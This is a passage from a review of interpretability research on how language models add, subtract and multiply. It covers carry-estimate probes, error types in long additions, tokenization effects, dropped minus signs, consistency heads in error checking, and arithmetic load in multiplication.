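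The researchers also used two probes to correct the model's answers. One reads the last digit of the raw sum and the other estimates the carry potential. The method keeps the model's digit if it equals the raw sum plus a plausible carry, and otherwise calculates a new digit from the two probes. A carry is plausible if it is the whole-number part of any potential within 0.1 of the estimate. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, readings of 5 and 1.51 allow only a 6. If the second reading were 1.96, the method would accept 6 or 7.

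The table compares this with a single probe that predicts the correct digit directly and always replaces the model's output. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Measure | Original | Two-probe check | Direct replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | digits correct | 86.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | whole answers correct | 28.1 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | digits correct | 72.9 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
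| Gemma-3-4B | whole answers correct | 31.7 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | digits correct | 93.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | whole answers correct | 56.3 | 57.1 | 64.4 |

In Qwen3-4B, the check fixed 30 per cent of wrong digits and left 98 per cent of correct ones unchanged. Without the tolerance of 0.1, it fixed more errors but also changed many correct digits near the thresholds, and whole-answer accuracy fell to 23.2 per cent.

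In a version without the tolerance, digit accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent when the true carry replaced the carry estimate, but only to 90.5 per cent when the true raw sum replaced the raw-sum reading. The carry estimate is therefore the less reliable of the two signals. The correction method overrides the output without changing the calculation inside the model, although *The Shape of Addition* calls the results causal validation. The probes are also small networks trained on correct values, and they may extract information the model doesn't use.

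### Why training might leave the carry imprecise

The researchers also examined small transformers trained only on addition. A partly trained one had similar paths and the same kind of error curve, but a fully trained one had more isolated clusters. The noise may therefore come more from incomplete learning than from a limit of the architecture.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) offers a possible reason why the carry remains a noisy estimate after training. The loss at each step covers only the next token, so when a model writes the leading digit, information about later columns lowers the loss only by helping the model get that digit right.

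When four-layer transformers trained on three-digit sums wrote the units digit first, and so needed no lookahead, probes at "=" for the other two digits did little better than guessing. When the models wrote the hundreds digit first, a probe read the tens digit correctly 29 per cent of the time in models that received numbers as single digits and 69 per cent in models that received each number whole. For the units digit, the figures were 13 and 56 per cent. The models that received single digits still solved the task with high accuracy, so a model can get the leading digit right without fully working out the later ones.

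### Errors in sums of up to 100 digits

For AI-rithmetic, Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Gemma 3 27B, all released by 2025. They gave each model 100 two-number sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The evidence consists only of the models' answers, and some of these models may reason out of sight before replying.

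The team sorted the errors into three main types:

- In a runaway error, the answer is at least 50 per cent longer than it should be, sometimes by thousands of digits.
- In a misalignment error, the first six digits or more match what the sum would be if one number moved up to ten places left or right. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but an answer starting with 567900 would fit 5555550 + 123456.
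- In a near-carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right has a total of 9, or one too low when that total is 10. Answering 39 to 10 + 19 is an example.

Misalignment and near-carry errors were about equally common across the models, with 8,081 answers that fitted only the misalignment test, 9,347 that fitted only the near-carry test and 543 that fitted both. Their combined share varied from model to model:

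| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two types (%) | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were near-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers.

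Noise explains the near-carry errors well. The potential is between 0.9 and 1 when the column to the right totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 when it totals 10. Near-carry errors are therefore exactly the off-by-one errors that noise should cause within 0.1 of the threshold. Noise does not explain misalignment, which gives the model the wrong raw sums, or runaway answers, in which the model fails to stop. It also does not explain the errors that fit none of these types.

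Bie and colleagues found that near-carry errors behave much like independent events. If a model fails at each near carry with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are near carries, so with p at 1 per cent, a model would avoid such errors in a 100-digit sum about 82 per cent of the time. On sums with exactly 15 near carries, this formula predicted the position of the first error closely for Gemma 3 27B and less well for some other models, which were unusually accurate at the last near carry.

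The formula assigns the same error risk to every near carry. If noise is the cause, near carries with a potential of 0.99 should produce errors more often than those with a potential of 0.91. Sorting the same errors by potential would test this.

### Pairing the right digits

To write one digit of a 60-digit sum, a model has to find the two digits with the same place value among 120 candidates. Many of those digits are identical, so attention heads have to rely on position. If a head reads one number a place too far along, the model adds digits with different place values. When it then moves one place along in each number, the shift continues, which would explain why so many wrong answers match a shifted sum for six digits or more. Bie and colleagues inferred the shifts from the answers and did not examine the attention heads.

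The most common shifts were one token long, which suggests that tokenization affects them. Models with single-digit tokens typically shifted by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use three-digit tokens, typically shifted by three.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that how digits are grouped can substantially affect accuracy. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding numbers with seven to nine digits. These models normally split numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Inserting commas forced them to group from the right, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the improvement was not mainly due to commas being familiar.

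The gain came mostly from sums whose answer is longer than either operand:

| Number | Tokens without commas | Tokens with commas (commas omitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| 3529456 | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| 11831536 | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Without commas, the tokens of the answer do not line up with those of the operands, because 830 in the operand is in units of ten thousand while 118 in the answer is in units of a hundred thousand. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 per cent of such sums right. In nearly all the sums it got wrong, the first three digits of its answer were correct and the fourth was wrong. When the tokens did line up, accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of carries.

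When the numbers were written with commas, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors in 1,300 sums, and 24 of them were off by one in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token is added to that digit, so these errors look like the near-carry errors of later models.

The problem persists in some newer models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Bie and colleagues found a pattern that repeats every three digits in GPT-5's accuracy. The same pattern appears in the misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in those of the models with single-digit tokens.

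*IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1 8B that had trouble with the same grouping. A version that aligned numbers from the right often failed to learn, probably because it first had to work out the length of the whole number.

### Tokens for reading and tokens for writing

Baeumel and colleagues also varied the tokens of the operands and those of the answer separately in their small models, which for this test wrote the units digit first. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints of each kind, in per cent:

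| Operands | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| In single digits | 100 | 98.9 |
| As one token each | 98.6 | 85.3 |

They conclude that the answer's tokens matter most, because training runs with the same kind of answer followed similar curves. In the table, however, splitting the operands helps as much as splitting the answer. The experiment also can't settle the question of misalignment, since every number had three digits.

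### Noise that grows with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a more general kind of noise. They suppose that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up over a long text, and that the model outputs a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable values, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly occur. When q is 2, the accuracy on numbers of length c is

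accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

When r is 0.0004, accuracy is 99.8 per cent at 20 digits, 63 per cent at 50 and 22 per cent at 100. A fixed risk of error per digit that also gave 63 per cent at 50 digits would give 83 per cent at 20 and 40 per cent at 100. Raju and Netrapalli report that a fixed risk fits their data poorly. This doesn't contradict Bie and colleagues, who tested independence only for near carries. A single misalignment, by contrast, can ruin the whole answer.

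The formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on long additions but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did fit Pro when the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise uses different methods for different lengths. All three models wrote out reasoning before answering, so these results do not describe a single forward pass.

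The most practical evidence that attention to the wrong digits causes errors comes from a prompt that labels each digit with its place. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 392 becomes 3x² + 9x + 2. With this prompt, Flash did better on long multiplications than Pro did with an ordinary one.

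## Subtraction and error checking: correct values the model does not report

Most of the addition errors described so far come from calculations that are slightly off. But when the answer to a subtraction is negative, a model often gets the number right and omits the minus sign. The high subtraction scores in earlier sections do not reflect this problem, because both Nikankin and colleagues and *Modular Arithmetic* excluded negative answers.

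### Missing minus signs

In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models on subtraction with numbers that each model receives as single tokens. These were 0 to 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma-2, and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. Half of the problems had positive answers and half had negative ones, and each problem appeared in five wordings.

Qwen3-8B solved almost every addition problem but only about 57 per cent of subtraction problems. OLMo-2-32B solved more than 99 per cent of addition problems and about 56 per cent of subtraction problems. Most of the failures were on problems with negative answers. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were nearly perfect when the answer was positive, but got less than 5 per cent right when it was negative.

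For 3 − 7, which is −4, the typical error is to answer 4. Writing the problem as −7 + 3 doesn't help. To separate the two parts of the answer, Jobanputra and colleagues scored negative answers once with the sign and once without it. The table also shows the effect of putting five solved examples in the prompt, and the scores of the instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests. All figures are percentages:

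| Model | No examples, sign counted | No examples, sign ignored | Five examples, sign counted | Five examples, sign ignored | Instruction-tuned, sign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
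| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100 |

Without examples, only the OLMo-2 models consistently got the size of the answer right, so most of the others made errors beyond the sign. Examples largely corrected the size but not the sign. With ten examples, Qwen3-14B got the size right 88.9 per cent of the time, but its accuracy with the sign fell to 15.1 per cent. The examples may mainly show the model what an answer looks like, which would discourage minus signs if most of them had positive answers.

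The prompts may account for some of the errors. At least three of the five wordings ask for the "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 7 is 4, not −4. Llama-3-8B also did badly on addition here, although it got 97 per cent of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, so the wording or the larger numbers must have lowered its accuracy.

The comparison with instruction-tuned models isn't entirely fair either, because those models could write up to 500 tokens, enough to work out the answer in steps, while the pretrained ones were limited to 20. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning itself helped, and they found subtractions with negative answers in OLMo-2's instruction data.

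### A sign that a probe can read

Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of three of the pretrained models to predict whether the answer should be positive or negative. The probes were 100 per cent accurate for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.7 per cent accurate for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could have memorised the 90 single-digit subtractions with two different numbers, but the probes were also at least 99 per cent accurate on numbers that take several tokens, where memorising is much harder. The researchers conclude that the models represent the sign but fail to pass it on to the output.

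To output −4, a model normally has to write the minus sign first, as a separate token. At that moment, the minus sign competes with the digit 4. Ignoring the final rescaling, the gap between them is

logit of "−" − logit of "4" = (output weights for "−" − output weights for "4") · h

where h is the vector after the last layer. The probe uses different weights, chosen to separate positive from negative answers as well as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minus sign is 6 logits behind the digit when the answer is positive and 2 behind when it is negative. A probe could tell the two cases apart perfectly, but the model would still write the digit first every time. For negative answers, the digit would be about 7.4 times as probable as the minus sign.

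The probes may also be detecting which number is smaller rather than the sign of the answer. In subtraction, the answer is negative whenever the first number is smaller than the second, and Yan's probes could detect which number was smaller even in addition problems, where it doesn't matter. Jobanputra and colleagues did not change the sign information to see whether the output changed, so it is unclear whether the models use it.

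### What subtraction shares with addition

Addition and subtraction seem to use much the same route to bring the operands to the last token. Zhang and colleagues found that the key attention heads in LLaMA2-7B, such as L13H11, are largely the same for all four basic operations. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that in Llama-3-8B the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16 for both operations. In OLMo 2 7B, the first operand arrives in layer 17 for addition but layer 19 for subtraction.

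The neurons that work on the result differ more. For each layer of Llama-3-8B, *Modular Arithmetic* compares the 100 neurons most specific to a given digit position in addition with the 100 most specific to it in subtraction. On average, the two lists shared about 19 neurons for the units, 9 for the tens and 20 for the hundreds. Two random sets of 100 from about 14,000 neurons would usually share one or none, so the overlap is small but far above chance.

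This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the full groups contain thousands of neurons in each layer, and a neuron can belong to both groups without being in either top 100. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, and among those the overlap between operations was much larger, at 54 per cent. Some of these neurons respond to a range of results.

Because these studies include no negative answers, they can't show how a pretrained model works out the sign. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) explains that toy models trained on both addition and subtraction do it by tracking borrows. In 325 − 329, the units column has to borrow from the tens and the tens column from the hundreds, but the hundreds column has nothing left to borrow from, so the answer is negative.

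The answer's sign affects every digit. For example, 325 − 129 is +196 but 325 − 329 is −004, although both subtract a units digit of 9 from a 5. The toy model determines the sign at "=" and writes it first, then attends to it when calculating the digits.

A pretrained model that answers 4 to 3 − 7 gets the digit right but omits the minus sign. Subtracting 7 from 3 modulo 10 would give 6, so the model must be doing something else. It might use its comparison of the two numbers to choose the digit but not the sign, or it might have learned the distance between 3 and 7 regardless of their order.

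### Checking a sum without recalculating it

A similar problem occurs when a model has to judge somebody else's arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small instruction-tuned models short word problems with written solutions. In one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane has 13 apples. The model has to complete "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

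The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer or in both. All the numbers to be added had one digit, and all the results, right or wrong, were between 10 and 19. A model got credit for a pair of solutions only if it rejected the wrong one and accepted the correct one, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly:

| Model | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples |
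|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

All four models always gave the correct result when the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". Yet three of them scored below chance at detecting the error when the same wrong number appeared twice, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in particular tended to call such solutions valid. The mathematics model was the worst at spotting these repeated errors, although it was the best at spotting a mismatch.

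Bertolazzi and colleagues explain this with "consistency heads", attention heads that compare the number in the final answer with the number after the equals sign. One is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that receives numbers as single digits. When the solution has 16 in both places, the 1 attends strongly to the earlier 1 and the 6 to the earlier 6. When one number is 13 and the other 16, only the first digits show this pattern. The head therefore responds the same way to a repeated 16 as to a repeated 13.

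To confirm that these heads affect the judgement, the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six heads with patterns, amplified about threefold, from a solution whose two numbers differed. The model then detected many more of the errors, while changing six other heads did not have this effect. The heads therefore influence the judgement, but the replacement gives the model a false sign of a mismatch and doesn't make it check the addition.

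### A correct result that arrives too late

Linear probes found the correct result in Qwen-2.5-1.5B only in its higher layers, but the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. An attention head can copy only what earlier layers have added to a token's vector, so these heads cannot use a result that the model computes later. Heads in later layers could use it, but most of the checking in the identified circuit happens in the middle layers.

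Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the correct result available in an earlier layer. In "5 + 8 = 16", the model has computed by layer 22, at the digit 1, that the next digit should be 3. They added the layer 22 vector at the 1 to the layer 1 vector at the written 6, so the later layers could process the written digit together with information about the correct one.

With this change, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 per cent (presumably percentage points). Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. A model that just rejected more solutions would be marked wrong on correct ones, so the gain probably reflects better detection. Similar changes helped Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini considerably and Llama-3.2-3B less.

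Timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3-Mini detected more repeated errors than the other models, and probes could partly read the correct result in its middle layers, which fits the timing explanation. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which detected the fewest. The tests cover only single-digit additions in small models. Kamath and colleagues' results for "18+5=23" suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku does more than match digits.

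### Detecting errors from the model's activations

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for correct answers inside Gemma 2 2B IT when its written answers were wrong. This instruction-tuned model writes numbers one digit at a time. It got 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit additions wrong, about 1 per cent. All but one of these answers had the wrong hundreds digit, which the model writes first.

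The researchers selected 800 additions, about half with right answers, and trained probes on the vector at "=". One type of probe reads the hundreds digit from a position on a circle, as Levy and Geva's probes did.

In the last layers, this probe identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92 per cent accuracy. A second probe of the same type, trained to identify the correct digit, also exceeded 90 per cent. Small neural networks and logistic regression did about as well, but a probe that had to place all ten digits along one straight line failed.

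A probe that only copied the model's output would find the correct digit about half the time on this set. Another probe might do better by reading the operands and adding them itself. To test for this, Sun and colleagues checked layer 5, where probes could read each operand digit with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but probes for the correct answer still failed. The later layers must therefore supply information about the result, though the researchers describe this information as partial and noisy. The probes that recovered correct digits from Qwen3-4B's failed ten-digit sums used similar information.

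They also trained detectors to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Most exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, and some approached 95. Results were similar for a mixture of additions and subtractions, and for Phi-3, another small model.

The detectors may work partly by recognising difficult sums. Suppose every error occurred when the tens digits add up to 9, as they do in about a tenth of random sums. A detector that flagged all such sums would catch every error and wrongly flag a tenth of the correct answers. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be 95 per cent accurate without any information about the correct digit. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult sums would rule this out.

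In normal use, errors are also much rarer than in the test. If a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, in 10,000 ordinary sums it would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct answers.

### From detection to correction

Sun and colleagues then applied the detectors to 685 written steps from school word problems, each in a fixed format such as "<123+456=579>". Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85 per cent accurate on these steps. The best accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the model could write its reasoning freely.

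One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The researchers then added a remark that the flagged step looked suspicious and had the model recalculate it. The model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 per cent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With the stronger wording "That's definitely wrong", it corrected only 16 and changed one correct answer.

False alarms therefore did little harm, but most of the errors remained. A second attempt uses the same weights, so it is unlikely to help if those weights cannot turn the information about the correct digit into the right output. The researchers did not test whether the correct digit was readable in the steps the model failed to correct.

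### When readable information becomes usable

In the validation experiments, giving the correct result to earlier layers changed the model's judgement. This is direct evidence that the model can use the result if it is available at an early enough layer.

There is no comparable evidence for the missing minus signs. Jobanputra and colleagues read the sign at the last layer, after which only the output weights remain, so timing could matter there too. Strengthening the representation of the sign in an earlier layer would be a useful test. If the model then wrote −4 for 3 − 7 and still wrote 4 for 7 − 3, the information would have been usable but too weak. If nothing changed, the probe might have found a comparison of the operands that the model doesn't use to choose the sign.

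## Multiplication: why exact products fail

Models usually fail when they multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps, and they most often get the middle digits of the answer wrong. Those digits depend on far more intermediate results than any digit of a sum does.

### Multiplying column by column

Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. In 36 × 59, the product 6 × 9 belongs in the units column, 3 × 9 and 6 × 5 belong in the tens, and 3 × 5 belongs in the hundreds:

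| Column | Digit products | Raw total | Carry in | Total | Digit out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 × 9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 | 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 5 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 2124. In general, with columns counted from 0 at the units:

raw total r(k) = Σ over i + j = k of a(i) × b(j)

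digit out = (r(k) + c(k)) mod 10

carry out c(k+1) = (r(k) + c(k)) / 10, rounded down

Apart from the raw total, this is column addition. But when two numbers are added, a column contains two digits and the carry is 0 or 1. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the columns look like this:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products in the column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
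| Digit products that can affect the digit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Largest possible carry in | 0 | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

A rough estimate is usually enough to find the leading digit, even though that digit depends on all 16 products. It can fail in cases like 316 × 316 = 99,856 and 317 × 317 = 100,489, where a tiny change in the operands turns a leading 9 into a 1. The units digit is also easy, because it depends only on the product of the operands' last digits. Neither shortcut works for the middle digits. To get the ten-thousands digit of an answer near 40 million from an estimate alone, a model would need an error of at most a few thousand, or about one part in 10,000.

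### Small products

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied small products in pretrained models. Nikankin and colleagues used only answers below 1,000. Even in that range, Llama-3-8B was less accurate on multiplication than on the other operations and needed more attention heads for it.

They found the same kinds of heuristic neuron as in addition. Neuron 8084 in layer 31, for example, has the label "the answer is divisible by 5", and the tokens it promotes most include 320, 360, 770 and 630. Rules like this are easy to apply to products, because a product is divisible by 5 exactly when at least one operand is. The remainder when a product is divided by any given number depends only on the operands' remainders, so 36 × 59 must end in 4 because 6 × 9 does. Range rules can supply the approximate size, so in a three-digit answer only the tens digit lacks an obvious rule.

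Circles are less convenient for products than for sums. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 180°, the position of their sum, 95, but their product, 2124, is at 144°. To reach 144°, a model would have to turn through 216° nine times, which it cannot do by combining the two positions as the Clock algorithm does.

This may partly explain why the helix does worse on multiplication. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's GPT-J experiments, the helix recovered only 66 per cent of the real vector's effect on a × 1.5, well below its share for addition. Because the multiplier was fixed, this is weak evidence about products in which both operands vary.

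A linear representation could still help a model estimate a product's size, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the operands' logarithms. Zhu and colleagues could read approximate logarithms from LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B with probes, but only in addition problems.

### The ends and the middle of a long product

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, compared the first and last digits of longer products. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and measured how much confidence the model placed in the correct digit. The table gives averages over ten problems of each size:

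| Model | Digits | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with correct earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 2 × 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2-13B | 5 × 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 × 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 × 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The product of 592 × 392 is 232,064. Both Llama 2 models tested predicted the first digit, 2, with high confidence. Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably round the problem to 600 × 400, which gives 240,000. The last digit, 4, can be found from 2 × 2 alone, but the models produced it in only about 20 per cent of runs.

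The most common output in place of the sixth digit was an end-of-text marker, so in many runs the models stopped after five digits. Their errors on the last digit therefore don't show that they cannot multiply 2 by 2. The models get the last digit right more often when the earlier digits are correct. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's internal state differs after right and wrong digits. A simpler possibility is that correct digits make it clearer how many are still to come.

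*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B learn to multiply numbers of three to five digits. It reports that accuracy was high for the digits at both ends of the answer and low for those in the middle, with a larger drop for longer numbers.

Small transformers trained on arithmetic have the same difficulty. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) tested them on five-digit numbers multiplied by numbers with some digits set to zero, which controlled how many digit products fell into each column. Accuracy dropped in the columns where more products overlapped. When one of the numbers has a single digit, no products overlap, but carries remain. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that models still learn the two outermost digits fastest: the units digit, which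 needs no carry, and the leading digit, which is just the final carry.

### Errors that keep their parity

Bolton and colleagues examined what their five small models' wrong answers have in common. Their 16,991 problems include every product of one- or two-digit numbers, plus random samples of larger ones.

The wrong answers were usually close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1 per cent on average, which would be about 23 for 36 × 59 = 2124. This model wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7 per cent of them had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. For 36 × 59, a typical error would therefore be 2144 rather than 2134. Wrong digits chosen at random would match the correct digit's parity 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share it.

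The effect was weaker or absent in the other models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (%) | Products correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0 | 28.8 |

Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate to show any pattern. But accuracy doesn't explain the differences among the Qwen models, since the one with the strongest effect was not the most accurate.

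Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B represents parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit the Fourier features of period 2 that other researchers have found. But a period-2 feature of the whole answer gives only the parity of the units digit. The parity of the tens digit also depends on the carry. In 36 × 59, the tens digit is even because 57 + 5 is even, where 57 is 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 and 5 is the carry from 6 × 9. To represent that parity, the model would need a feature for the parity of the digit it is about to write, or a feature of period 20 for the whole answer. Bolton and colleagues studied only outputs, so they could not tell whether Qwen3.5-2B has either.

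The errors were different in the highest columns, where most wrong digits were off by one (64 per cent in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands column). Bolton and colleagues attribute this to noise in the carries, but any method that gets within about 1 per cent of the right answer will tend to miss a leading digit by one, whether or not it uses carries. These errors also explain the loss of parity in these columns, because a digit that is off by one always has the wrong parity.

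The carry-noise formula that predicted where errors occur in long additions fitted Qwen3.5-2B's results on two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Bolton and colleagues suspect that the errors are too entangled for the formula to fit, because the model has to compute several products and then add them. In the long additions, the model added the digits in most columns correctly and only the carry was uncertain, whereas in multiplication the column total before the carry can also be wrong.

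The carry potential also varies much more in multiplication. It stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but reaches 17 in the hundreds column of 99 × 99. If the model's error grows with the size of what it estimates, no single noise level can fit all products. Carries do still matter, since products without any, such as 40 × 22, were more often correct than products with carries. The three-by-four-digit problems included too few products without carries to compare.

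### Arithmetic load

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, propose a simple measure of how hard a product is, which they call arithmetic load:

load = (digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 6 × 2 = 12 for 400 × 300. If neither number contains a zero, multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit number has a load of 49, and multiplying two four-digit numbers has a load of 64. The load ignores carries, but it is always at least four times the number of non-zero digit products.

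They presented the same 10,000 problems as text, as images and, for some models, as speech, and also tried versions with the numbers spelled out in words. For each model and format, they then fitted a curve:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × load)))

The table gives the load at which each curve falls to 50 per cent, with R² for numerals as text:

| Model | Numerals | Number words | Image of numerals | Image of words | R², numerals |
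|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 0.52 |

The curves are steep, with GPT-4o's predicted accuracy falling from 64 per cent for a three-digit number times a four-digit number to 18 per cent for two four-digit numbers. Load alone accounts for half or more of the variation in correctness for most models, though the fit is much poorer for Qwen3-VL-235B. Balter and colleagues found that counting the intermediate steps did only slightly better.

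Balter and colleagues also checked whether the models could read the numbers, and report more than 99 per cent accuracy in every format, even where multiplication failed. They conclude that the models fail mainly at computing. The near-identical thresholds of the first four models support this. Grok 4.20 is harder to explain, because its threshold falls from 69.9 to 50.8 when the numbers appear as words in an image. It may read the numbers accurately when that is its only task but lose accuracy when it also has to convert and multiply them.

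These results do not measure what a model can compute in a single forward pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at around 360, when multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

### Learning from written steps that disappear

A small transformer can learn exact four-digit multiplication without written steps, but only with the right training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two identical networks from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. Each had two layers and four attention heads per layer. Both wrote numbers with the units digit first, so each carry went into the next digit to be written.

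One network trained only on problems and answers got about 1 per cent of products right, although 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

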